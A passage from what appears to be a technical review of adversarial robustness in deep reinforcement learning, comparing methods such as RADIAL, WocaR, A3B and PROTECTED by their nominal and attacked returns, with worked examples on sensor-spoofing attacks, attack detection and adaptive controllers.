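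At ε = 0.15, RADIAL scores 842 points less than the standard policy without attacks and 2,525 more under attack, so it breaks even when 25 per cent of episodes are attacked. Variation between test episodes alone puts this figure anywhere from about 22 to 29 per cent. The standard policy is therefore best when fewer than 25 per cent of episodes are attacked, RADIAL between 25 and 77 per cent, and the penalised policy above 77 per cent.

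A stronger attack would change these thresholds. Belaire and colleagues list the same unattacked scores for standard PPO and RADIAL, but under a different gradient attack the standard policy scored −27 and RADIAL scored 3,911, so RADIAL breaks even at 18 per cent.

### When the average misleads

The break-even formula assumes that attacks are equally common whichever policy is in use. A real attacker may leave a robust machine alone because attacking it achieves little. If RADIAL were never attacked, it would do better than the standard policy once 21 per cent of the standard policy's episodes were under attack, compared with 25 per cent when both policies are attacked equally often.

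Attackers can also choose when to strike. Suppose a collision loses 10 points on most drives but 1,000 on the 1 per cent of drives when a pedestrian is standing by the obstacle. An attacker who strikes only on those drives reduces the trusting car's average return to −0.1. A car that always stops does better, earning 2, even though attacks are far rarer than the break-even frequency of 40 per cent. That frequency doesn't apply here because it was calculated from the attacked return on typical drives.

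How often attacks succeed is a poor guide to the damage they do, because their timing within a drive also matters. Belaire and colleagues tested motorway agents against an attacker who waits for critical moments. Only 5 per cent of the attempts against RADIAL changed its action, but its score fell from above 22 to 4.2. A regret-trained agent that had practised against increasingly sophisticated attackers changed its action in 60 per cent of attempts and still scored 20.1.

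Some failures end the machine's working life, so later successes cannot offset them. Suppose that 1 per cent of drives are under attack and the first collision destroys the car. A car that relies on its sensor completes 99 clean drives on average and earns 980 points in total. A car that always stops needs 490 drives to earn as much, but it can keep driving after that. If the car is meant to serve for thousands of drives, always stopping is the better policy even at this low attack rate. In such cases, a limit on the probability of failure over the machine's lifetime is more useful than any weight on average return.

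### The perturbation budget as a second setting

The budget ε determines which attacks the objective includes, and κ determines their weight. In the HalfCheetah results, the standard policy scored higher than both robust policies at ε = 0.075, with and without an attack. If real sensor errors never exceed that size, no attack frequency justifies either robust policy under the attack tested. At ε = 0.15, an attack frequency of 25 per cent is enough to justify RADIAL. It therefore makes sense to choose ε first, based on what an attacker could physically do to the sensor, and then decide how much nominal return to give up.

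The training budget ε can be smaller than the largest attack the designer expects. Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL's Atari agents at 1/255 and tested them at up to 5/255. At the largest budget, the score on Bank Heist fell only from 1,350 to 1,183, but on RoadRunner it fell from 44,495 to 23,820, so the smaller training budget left a serious weakness in that game. Training at the larger budget lowers nominal return, as Li and colleagues' results for RoadRunner showed. A larger ε also does not guarantee robustness to other kinds of change, such as the contrast and rotation shifts Korkmaz used to test adversarially trained agents.

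The weight κ and the perturbation budget ε interact during training. Oikarinen and colleagues raised ε from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million of 4.5 million robust training steps on Atari. The DQN version's adversarial loss is zero when ε is zero, so the agent first learned under an almost ordinary objective and faced the full budget only in the last half million steps. Two runs with the same κ and final ε can therefore affect nominal return quite differently if one raises ε sooner.

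## Can robustness be confined to the states where it matters?

A fixed weight or perturbation budget treats every state alike, but robustness is useful only where a wrong action would be harmful and an attacker can keep the policy from identifying the true state. A car crossing an empty car park in fog cannot determine its exact position, but steering slightly wrong does no harm. One bad turn could destroy a car beside a cliff, but an attacker cannot easily cause it if a tamper-proof sensor measures the distance to the edge. The obstacle with swapped readings meets both conditions. Most methods focus on either the harm or the uncertainty.

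### Estimating the cost of a mistake

WocaR, the worst-case value method that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, finds costly states with its second value function, which assumes an attack at every later step. The training target for each recorded step is

y = r + γ × [ min over a′ in A(s′) of Qʷ(s′, a′) ].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and Qʷ is the worst-case value network's estimate. A(s′) contains every action the current policy would take for some allowed observation of s′. Liang and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation exactly gives the policy's true worst-case value.

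Suppose a car will reach the obstacle at its next step. If the policy always trusts its sensor, an attacker can make it drive to the blocked side, so the target uses −10. If the policy always stops, A(s′) contains only stopping, and the target uses 2.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the worst-case value with an agent that can walk home by two routes. One route passes so close to a bomb that even a small change of action can be fatal. A penalty on action changes may leave the agent on that route, while the worst-case value favours the other.

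WocaR also varies the action-change penalty from state to state. It multiplies the penalty by

w(s) = value of the best action − value of the worst action.

At the obstacle, driving to the clear side is worth 10 and driving to the blocked side is worth −10, so the weight is 20. On an open road where the best and worst actions differ by 1 point, the weight is 1. In a sample of states from Pong, the ball was close to the player's paddle in the state with the highest weight, and the choice of move made little difference in the state with the lowest.

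This weight may identify critical states poorly when the policy can choose extreme actions. It depends on every possible action, including those no allowed perturbation could induce. Turning the wheel fully on a motorway would be disastrous at almost any moment, so nearly every state would get a high weight. A competent policy also rarely tries the worst action, so the network has little data for estimating that action's value. One large underestimate could make a harmless state look critical.

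The worst-case values can be wrong too. A(s′) is hard to compute exactly, so Liang and colleagues bound the network's outputs layer by layer, and the resulting set may include actions that no attacker could cause. The estimated worst-case value is then too low, and the policy may avoid a safe state. On Walker2d and Ant, the estimates followed the same trend during training as the return under a strong learned attacker. But the estimates and returns were on different scales, so the comparison does not show how pessimistic the estimates were.

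### Does weighting the states help?

On HalfCheetah, removing the weights from WocaR made it less robust, mainly against learned attackers. Adding them to the ordinary action-change penalty made that method more robust. Liang and colleagues report that the weights helped both methods on all four robots, but attribute most of WocaR's improvement to the worst-case value term. On Hopper, training with that term and no penalty still gave better results under attack than two alternating methods that also had no penalty. The comparisons are charted without exact scores, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

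Later work casts doubt on both conclusions. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* reports that WocaR's released code does not include the state weights, so it is unclear whether the published scores came from that code. The 2026 study also trained policies with the worst-case value term alone and tested them against a large set of learned attackers. The table compares their returns with those of policies trained with only the ordinary penalty.

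| Task | Worst-case value alone, no attack → worst attack | Ordinary penalty alone, no attack → worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,317 → 596 | 3,555 → 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 6,403 → 185 | 6,129 → 401 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,666 → −89 | 4,903 → 3,796 |

The worst-case value term kept a high nominal return but gave little protection. On Hopper it also did slightly worse under attack than both alternating methods, reversing Liang and colleagues' ranking. The study promotes a competing method, though it gave every method the same 2 million training steps and searched for good settings for each. It did not test the full version of WocaR, which lost 0 to 8 per cent of nominal return in Liang and colleagues' own tests on four Atari games. Testing that version with and without the weights, against the same large set of attackers, would show whether the weights help.

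### Attacks that leave part of the reward attainable

WocaR penalises action changes most heavily in critical states. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott and colleagues instead weaken the training attacker in those states, so that the agent can still learn to cross places like the narrow bridge described earlier.

Let Q*(s, a) be the best return attainable without an attack, and Qʷ(s, a) now the best return attainable against the strongest allowed attacker. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it can still earn at least

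(1 − α) Qʷ(s, a) + α Q*(s, a).

At α = 0, every attack within the budget qualifies, while at α = 1, only those that do not reduce the best attainable return qualify.

At the obstacle, the best attainable return is 10 without an attack and 2 against the strongest attacker. With α = 0.6, a return of at least 6.8 must remain attainable under attack. If the attacker swaps a random share p of the readings, a car that follows its sensor earns 10 − 20p on average, so p can be up to 16 per cent. The attacker may also swap every reading, because a policy adapted to this attack could drive to the side reported as blocked and earn 10. The condition therefore protects the return of a fully adapted policy, which can be much higher than the return of the current one.

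Weakening every attack by the same proportion would protect a larger share of the return in some states than in others. Suppose a bridge takes 20 steps to cross and a weakened attack has a 10 per cent chance of causing a fall at each step. The agent then reaches the far side only 12 per cent of the time, although the same attack might do no harm on open ground.

Schott and colleagues illustrate the idea on a small grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and earns 1 point for reaching the top-left corner. Some cells along the way end the episode with a reward of −1. The attacker changes where the agent's moves take it but does not change its observations.

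An ordinary planner goes to the goal, while a robust planner avoids the path. Both planners are given the rules of the grid in advance, so this avoidance cannot come from poor exploration or too little training data. Staying away from the goal and the dangerous cells earns 0, which is better than setting out if the expected failure rate is above one half. With α = 0.3, the planner reaches the goal while still allowing for some interference.

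To find the α = 0.3 plan, the algorithm first calculates the ordinary and worst-case values. It then starts with full attack strength everywhere and gradually reduces it wherever the value falls below the required minimum. Schott and colleagues can guarantee only that this settles on a locally stable solution, not that it finds the best overall one.

### When the agent chooses the safer option

The choice of α determines how much nominal return the agent will give up for safety. Suppose a safer option loses L points without an attack and gains G points in the worst case. The agent prefers it if, approximately,

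G > α/(1 − α) × L.

Stopping at the obstacle instead of trusting the sensor lowers nominal return by 8 points and raises worst-case return by 12. The agent therefore stops only if α, the weight on nominal return, is below about 0.6. This matches the threshold of κ = 0.4 for the weighted average of nominal and worst-case returns, because κ is the weight on the worst case.

The rule is approximate because an option's value under the worst permitted attack can be higher than its guaranteed minimum. If the safer option's value exceeds its minimum by more than the riskier option's does, the agent should switch to the safer option more readily. The published formula makes the agent switch less readily because it adds this correction to the threshold. The accompanying proof implies that the formula should subtract it.

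A much stronger attacker can make the agent less cautious. If the attacker can reduce every option to the same minimum return, the safer option gains nothing in the worst case, so G is 0 and the ordinary optimal policy remains the best choice at any α above 0. The agent can still learn to recover from disturbances during training, but it has no reason to take a safer route. The attacker's budget therefore has to be small enough that some routes remain safer than others.

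### The HalfCheetah experiment

For HalfCheetah, Schott and colleagues used observation attacks and replaced the exact values with network estimates. At each step, the algorithm tries 40 attack sizes and sets the limit at the largest one that keeps the estimated return of a slowly updated copy of the policy above the required minimum. It then draws the actual size at random, with a 99 per cent chance of staying within that limit. The average attack is about a fifth of the limit.

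Each run started from a SAC policy trained for 20 million steps and continued under attack for another 30 million, with three runs for each setting. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well across a wide range of attack sizes, and 0.6 worked best. Policies trained at a fixed attack size were robust mainly at that size. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, but the α = 0.6 policy scored higher at every attack size in the main test and without an attack. Against two other kinds of perturbation, the α = 0.6 policy was usually among the best, though policies trained for a particular size sometimes did slightly better.

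This evidence is encouraging but narrow. It covers one robot and one learning algorithm, and the scores appear only as curves, so readers cannot calculate the nominal loss precisely. Schott and colleagues did not compare their method with WocaR, the action-change penalty or alternating training. They tested gradient-based and random-direction attacks, but not a learned attacker. They also measured an attack by its total size across all readings, so their attack budget is not directly comparable with the usual per-reading ε.

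The value estimates can also fail during training, because the policy changes and reaches states where the network's estimates are poor. The attacks may then shrink to nothing or grow to the maximum size, and the policy may lose its robustness or even its ability to do the task when there is no attack. Schott and colleagues keep retraining the network to prevent this.

A real attacker has no reason to respect α and would probably strike hardest on the bridge, where the training attacks were weakest. If no policy could cross under such an attack, weakening the training attacks there did no harm. But if a better-prepared policy could have crossed, the training has left a serious weakness. To help measure this risk, one could attack the trained policy at full strength only in the states where training attacks were weak.

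### Weighing the possible true states

A policy can also adjust its caution according to which true states are plausible. Regret-based training considers the worst true state consistent with an observation, however unlikely. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) instead uses a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible true state.

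They define the adversarial counterfactual error as V(o) − U(b). V(o) is the policy's value if the observation o is correct and nobody attacks. U(b) is its value under attack, given the belief b. Training tries to keep this difference small while maximising the ordinary return. In practice, the algorithm adds up a simpler quantity at each step:

R(o, a) − Σₛ b(s) R(s, a).

This is the reward that action a would earn if the observation were correct, minus its average reward over the possible true states. At the obstacle, suppose the car assigns probability b to its readings being swapped. Driving then has an error of 20b and stopping has an error of 0. If the error has weight λ, driving scores 10 − 20λb and stopping scores 2, so the car drives when λb is below 0.4. At λ = 1, it drives if b is 10 per cent and stops if b is 50 per cent. Regret-based training would use an error of 20 in both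 cases.

The simpler quantity leaves out part of the attack's effect on later states. Belaire and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting difference, but the bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is below the largest possible return only if the attack changes the probabilities of the next observation by less than about 1 per cent.

### Where the belief comes from

Calculating the belief fully would use the earlier readings, a model of how the world changes and the attacker's strategy. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has access to neither the model nor the strategy. Belaire and colleagues therefore use only the current observation and assume the attacker wants to change the policy's action as much as possible.

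Their main method, A3B, samples possible true states near the observation. For each one, it divides the change in action that the observation would cause by the largest change an attacker could have caused from that state, which it estimates with a gradient search. It then gives each state a probability proportional to eᶻ, where z is this ratio, because a ratio near 1 means that the observation would have been a good choice for an attacker.

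Suppose there are two possible true states, and in either one the strongest attack would change the action by 2 units. The observation changes the action by 1.9 units if the first state is the true one and by 0.2 if the second is. Dividing these changes by 2 gives ratios of 0.95 and 0.1, so the method assigns the states probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent.

This belief describes what an attacker would do if present, but not how likely an attack is. A correct observation causes no change in action, so its ratio is 0, and the method therefore always gives the lowest possible weight to the case where nobody has tampered with the reading. For a car that trusts its sensor at the obstacle, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance of a swap even if no attack has ever happened. The car then drives only if λ is below about 0.55. Much of the balance between caution and nominal return therefore still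 depends on a weight the designer has to choose.

An attacker who knows the formula could also exploit it with a less disruptive false reading, which would make the true state seem less likely. This would probably weaken the attack, but a small change in action can do more harm than a large one. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how well changes in action measure the strength of an attack.

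### Returns with and without an attack

The table compares A3B with standard PPO. The attacked return is the lowest score under two attacks that plan one step at a time, plus a learned attacker for the four robots. Each score is the average of five policies.

| Task | Nominal return, standard → A3B | Nominal loss | Attacked return, standard → A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,128 → 3,766 | 362 (9%) | 128 → 2,580 |
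| Walker2d | 5,002 → 5,341 | −339 (−7%) | 427 → 4,931 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,794 → 5,538 | 256 (4%) | −388 → 4,478 |
| Ant | 5,620 → 5,580 | 40 (1%) | −121 → 3,205 |
| Motorway driving | 24.8 → 23.8 | 1.0 (4%) | 13.6 → 22.6 |
| Merging into traffic | 14.94 → 14.91 | 0.03 (0.2%) | 10.2 → 14.9 |

A3B also had a higher nominal return than the regret-based policy on all four robots. On HalfCheetah, it did better under attack too, where the regret-based policy's worst score was 4,022. A2B, a simpler version that does not compare the observation with the strongest possible attack, scored lower than A3B on every robot, both with and without an attack, so the comparison probably makes the belief more useful.

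The policies also moved differently in Belaire and colleagues' recordings. The standard policy ran fast on its back leg alone, while WocaR moved more steadily. A3B used both legs for stability but kept a wide range of motion.

The learned-attacker results need independent confirmation. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* left the method out of its comparison because training had not converged after 2 million steps. Longer training or different settings might have worked, but the method still has not been tested as extensively as the others.

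The score on Pong is also hard to explain. A3B kept the maximum score of 21 without an attack and scored 20.8 at worst, compared with −20 for the standard agent. Immediate rewards in Pong are mostly zero, so the error term should be mostly zero too. Some other part of the training may therefore be protecting the agent. Training the same agent with λ = 0 would help test this.

### Narrowing the belief with earlier readings

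A3B bases its belief mainly on the current observation, and Belaire and colleagues call their results from also using earlier observations preliminary. Sun and Zheng instead use the agent's history to rule out states before applying the max-min rule. On the grid with the gold and the bomb, their agent scored higher under a strong attack than a standard agent did with no attack.

The choice between the max-min rule and A3B's average over the possible states matters when a disaster is unlikely but very harmful. Suppose driving earns 10 points with probability 99.5 per cent and loses 1,000 otherwise, while stopping earns 2. Driving earns 4.95 on average, so maximising the average means driving. The max-min rule stops the car because it considers only the loss of 1,000. This makes it better suited to failures that the designer cannot accept, while the average is better suited to losses that later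 successes can offset.

A belief based on history can also rule out the true state if its assumptions are wrong. In the earlier lorry example, readings of 31 and then 28 metres narrowed the distance to between 28.5 and 30 metres, assuming that it had changed by at most half a metre. But suppose the lorry brakes unusually hard and the true distance drops from 29 to 27 metres. Both readings are still within the attacker's budget, yet the car's belief excludes any distance below 28.5 metres. A policy that used only the latest reading would have prepared for distances as short as 26 metres.

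## Can a policy adjust its caution while it operates?

A controller can adjust its caution while it operates by carrying several policies, some more cautious than others, and favouring whichever earns the highest return. If nobody attacks, it can run a policy close to the standard one and lose little nominal return. Liu and colleagues developed this idea in 2024 with PROTECTED, which builds a small set of policies in training and chooses among them between episodes. Methods based on beliefs over the true state adjust at every step instead.

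### Building the set

The set should contain a good response to every likely attacker and nothing redundant, so PROTECTED leaves out dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the policies already in the set earns at least as much against every attacker. Suppose the attacker at the obstacle swaps a fixed share of the readings, whichever side is clear. A car that trusts its sensor half the time earns 6 unattacked and −4 when every reading is false. A car that tosses a coin before each drive to choose between always trusting and always stopping earns the same averages, so the half-trusting policy is dominated.

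In each round of training, the algorithm looks for the new policy π with the largest value of

min over ω, max over ν, of [ J(π∘ν) − average of J(π′∘ν) ],

where ω is a mixture of the existing policies and π′ is drawn from it. The attacker ν in this search does not try to make the return as low as possible. It looks for conditions in which the new policy would earn much more than the existing ones.

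In the obstacle example, the search first finds the policy of following the sensor, which earns 10 when the readings are true. It then finds the policy of driving to the side reported as blocked, which earns 10 when every reading is swapped, 20 more than following the sensor. The third policy is to stop, which earns 2 when half the readings are swapped at random, while the other two average 0. No fourth policy helps against this kind of attacker. A car that switches among the three could eventually earn 10 per drive against an attacker who always swaps the readings, compared with the max-min guarantee of 2.

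For robots, the algorithm trains the new policy with PPO while it adjusts the attacker to widen the gap between the new policy and the best existing one. Liu and colleagues prove that an exact version of the search ends after finitely many rounds and produces a set of policies as close to optimal as the designer chooses, but the neural-network version has no such guarantee. On Ant, the first policy trains for 5 million steps, and each later one starts from its predecessor and trains for half as long, so a set of five takes 15 million steps. Liu and colleagues report a running time about twice that of earlier robust methods.

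### Reweighting after each episode

In operation, PROTECTED uses EXP3, an algorithm for bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one chosen. All the policies start with equal weights. Before each episode, the controller draws one at random in proportion to the weights and runs it to the end. It then divides the episode's reward by the probability of drawing that policy and adds the result to the policy's running score. A policy drawn with probability 0.2 that earns 3,000 points is credited with 15,000, which makes up for the episodes when the controller did not draw it. Each new weight is proportional to

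exp(η × running score),

where η sets how quickly the weights respond. The controller updates only a handful of numbers and never has to decide whether an attack is under way.

The guarantee concerns regret, which here means the total return of the best single policy in the set, judged in hindsight against the same attacks, minus the total the controller earned. (Belaire and colleagues use the word for the robustness gap.) For n policies, T episodes and a total reward of at most H per episode, the expected average regret is at most

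2H √( n log n / T ).

With five policies and 800 episodes, this is 2H × √(8.05/800), or about 0.2H. The controller may therefore have fallen short of the best policy by an average of 20 per cent of the maximum return per episode, a total equal to the maximum return from 160 episodes. The formula gives no guarantee for the first 32 episodes, and it takes about 12,900 episodes to guarantee an average shortfall of no more than 0.05H.

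These are upper limits, and the controller may learn faster. In Liu and colleagues' tests against fixed attackers, it identified the best policy within 800 episodes. That is acceptable in a simulator, but 800 half-hour drives take 400 hours, and a car that learns which policies are unsafe by crashing may be wrecked in the first collision. The bound limits average lost reward, not the number of crashes. A vehicle could start with most of the weight on a cautious policy, but it would still have to try the others to find out whether they were safe.

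### Why adaptation can be impossibly slow

The bound compares the controller only with policies in its own set. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always adapt efficiently if the comparison includes every possible policy and the attacker is unrestricted.

Their proof uses a task that works like a combination lock. At each of H steps the agent chooses between two actions. One wrong choice ruins the episode, and the only reward comes at the end. The attacker makes every state look the same, so the agent cannot tell when it has gone wrong. With 20 steps there are about a million sequences, and each failure rules out only one. (In the published version the same action is correct at every step, which an agent could discover quickly. The argument needs the correct action to vary in a way the agent does not know.)

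Such an attacker must be able to make the policy confuse states with very different consequences. If ε is small and the dynamics are smooth, states that look alike lead to similar rewards and next states. A car whose position estimate is off by 10 centimetres still ends up close to where it was meant to go, and the rewards along the way give some indication of how well it is doing. Liu and colleagues suggest that the impossibility result may not apply to such tasks, but they have not proved that fast adaptation is possible. Small errors can also add up over many steps, and the dynamics are not smooth during collisions and footfalls.

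A second theorem shows that a nearly perfect set of policies can be very large. In a task with two states, two actions and H steps, an attacker can choose at each step whether to swap the readings, which gives 2ᴴ patterns. Any set with fewer than 2ᴴ policies falls at least 0.25 points short of the best response to some pattern. For 10 steps, avoiding that shortfall takes at least 1,024 policies, but 0.25 points is a small part of the maximum return of 10, so the theorem does not show that a set must be this large to perform well. In the robot experiments, three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods.

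### Returns with five policies

The table gives the return without an attack and the lowest return under any attack tried. The middle column shows results for a control, which uses the same switching algorithm with three policies from earlier robust methods, including WocaR.

| Task and ε | WocaR alone | Switching among three earlier policies | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,616 → 2,390 | 3,624 → 2,442 | 3,652 → 2,526 |
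| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,156 → 2,722 | 4,193 → 3,158 | 6,319 → 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 6,032 → 4,269 | 6,294 → 4,328 | 7,095 → 4,411 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,596 → 3,164 | 5,617 → 3,246 | 5,769 → 4,312 |

PROTECTED did best in every row. Switching alone contributed little, since it improved on WocaR by less than 100 points in six of the eight comparisons. Most of PROTECTED's advantage therefore seems to come from having better policies to choose from.

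The comparison does not include a standard policy, so it does not directly measure nominal loss. Zhang and colleagues' standard PPO policies from 2021 scored 7,117 on HalfCheetah and 5,687 on Ant, which would make the loss almost zero on both. But standard SAC scored 10,985 on HalfCheetah, so the loss might be larger when measured against a stronger learning algorithm. The controller's scores also appear to be measured after it has found the right policy, which would exclude the reward lost during the search.

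The attacked score on Walker2d, and therefore the size of the improvement, is uncertain. A second table in the same publication lists the score as 4,239, with the same average and spread as a WocaR run in the row above, which looks like a copying error.

Liu and colleagues also switched a strong attack on and off while the Ant controller was running. In one series, the attack followed a regular cycle, with periods from 1,000 down to 100. In another, it could start or stop every 50 episodes, with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The weights shifted as the attack started and stopped, and the average return stayed above that of two fixed robust policies. Those two policies scored lower both with and without the attack, so a fixed policy from PROTECTED's own set might have beaten them too. Running the best of its five policies alone would show how much the adaptation added.

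### Forgetting old results

EXP3 gives old and recent episodes equal weight, so a long quiet period can slow its response to a new attack. The drone controller in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) gives older results less weight. It tallies successes and failures for each of five policies and multiplies the old tallies by 0.8 at every update, so after ten updates a result has about a tenth of its original influence. The controller then samples a plausible success rate for each policy from that policy's tally and uses the policy with the highest sampled rate.

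In their simulations, the best policy changed with the strength of the attack, which supports the case for switching. They report that switching earned 50 per cent more reward than existing robust methods under a strong gradient attack, and produced about 5 per cent more conflict-free flights than adversarial training. It is unclear whether forgetting caused these gains, because three other selection rules, including one without forgetting, earned similar rewards.

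Panda and Guo's regret bound grows with √(KMT log T), where K is the number of policies, M is the number of times the attack changes, and T is the number of steps. If the attack changes at every step, M equals T and the bound no longer guarantees any improvement over time. The success measure is also difficult to use in practice, because it compares value estimates for true and falsified observations, and a drone in flight has only the falsified ones. Panda and Guo prepared the selection rule with simulated attacks, where both kinds of observation are available.

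### Ensembles of filters

An ensemble can also run all its members at once and average their outputs. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) placed three filters in front of one driving policy. One adds random noise, one is a small network trained to reconstruct normal observations, and one keeps only the main patterns of variation in the data. The policy acts on the average of the filters' outputs.

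On a simulated motorway, a gradient attack cut the average reward from 30.63 to 5.87, and the ensemble raised it to 18.38. The collision rate rose from 0.03 to 0.50 under attack and fell to 0.09 with the ensemble. When the car merged into traffic, the ensemble raised the reward under attack from 2.90 to 11.49, close to the 11.93 earned without an attack.

The filters are always on, so they could lower nominal return, but Mohan and colleagues did not test the ensemble without an attack. Their attacker also targeted the policy as if it had no filters. An attacker who accounted for the filters would probably do more damage.

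### Switching when an attack is detected

A detector lets the controller run its standard policy until an input is flagged as suspicious. Lin (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, predicted each video-game frame from earlier ones and compared the policy's actions on the predicted and received frames. If the actions differed too much, the agent acted on the predicted frame.

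Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, used a supervising policy that detects attacks by comparing the reward received with the reward expected. It hands control to either a nominal or an adversarial policy, both of which keep learning. They first tested a version that was told when attacks occurred. With attacks lasting 200 steps on average, its nominal policy kept 99 per cent of the normal return when tested without an attack. A single PPO policy that had learned through the same attacks kept 47 per cent. Accurate switching can therefore preserve nearly all of the nominal return, at least on simple tasks and against errors that no attacker had optimised.

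Even an imperfect attack detector can make a robust policy worth using when attacks are rare. The virtual-attacker policy on HalfCheetah had a break-even frequency of 51 per cent when it ran all the time. Suppose a detector recognises 90 per cent of attacks at the start of an episode and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of clean episodes. Switching to the robust policy only on an alarm then raises the average return once about 1.2 per cent of episodes are under attack.

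### False alarms and delay

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step, the first false alarm in a clean episode of 1,000 steps would come after about 100 steps on average. A controller that then stayed cautious until the end would spend about 90 per cent of the episode in its robust mode and incur most of the nominal loss that switching was meant to avoid.

Recent detectors still make errors. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which mainly looks for hidden triggers planted during training, was tested on the game Breakout against an attack designed to evade it and optimised against an earlier version of the detector. It rated a random attacked step as more suspicious than a random clean one 83.7% of the time. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, report that their method for Atari games remained effective against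 attacks optimised to evade it.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response. At ten decisions per second, waiting for a third alarm adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres. Discarding suspicious readings is not always possible. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) notes that this approach suits tasks that do not require an action after every observation.

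Detection through reward is slower still because, as Havens and colleagues acknowledge, the agent must first get a bad result. On the road with three obstacles, a car that relies on its sensor until the first collision and then stops at the other two earns −10 + 2 + 2 = −6. The detour would have earned 7, but the car had to choose it before any sign of an attack. Learning when to switch also takes time. In *Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks* (2019), a similar supervising policy often chose the wrong sub-policy until about the 300th trial run.

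PROTECTED and the method from Havens and colleagues both need a reward signal that the attacker cannot falsify. A robot that calculates its reward from its own speed sensor lacks one if the attacker controls that sensor.

### Attackers who wait

An attacker can wait until the controller becomes less cautious and then strike. PROTECTED's regret bound still holds, but it is a weaker guarantee than it seems. The bound compares the controller with other policies against the attacks that actually took place, and a more cautious controller might never have provoked those attacks.

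In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) give an extreme example in which the adversary makes every later round a total loss if the player's first choice is a particular option. The player's ordinary regret is then zero, because no other choice in those later rounds would have helped, even though a player who had started differently would have lost nothing. They define policy regret, which accounts for how the adversary would have reacted to other choices, and prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory.

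They also describe an attack on EXP3. The adversary copies the algorithm's calculations and makes each option's loss equal to its current probability, so the option the algorithm is most likely to choose does worst. The probabilities become equal, and the cumulative losses grow in proportion to time. Someone falsifying sensor readings may not be able to set the losses that precisely, but could still attack hardest whenever the least cautious policy has the most weight.

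Guarantees are possible if the adversary reacts only to recent rounds and the player keeps each choice for a block of rounds longer than the adversary's memory. Average policy regret then falls more slowly than ordinary regret, so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds instead of four. Liu and colleagues switched their attacks on and off on a schedule or at random, so they did not test an attacker who reacts to the controller's weights.

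Waiting also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because the controller collects its full nominal return in the meantime. If a collision at the obstacle subtracts 1,000 points, one strike cancels the advantage that a trusting car builds up over a stopping one in about 125 quiet drives. The relaxed policy is therefore the worse choice only if strikes come more often than that.
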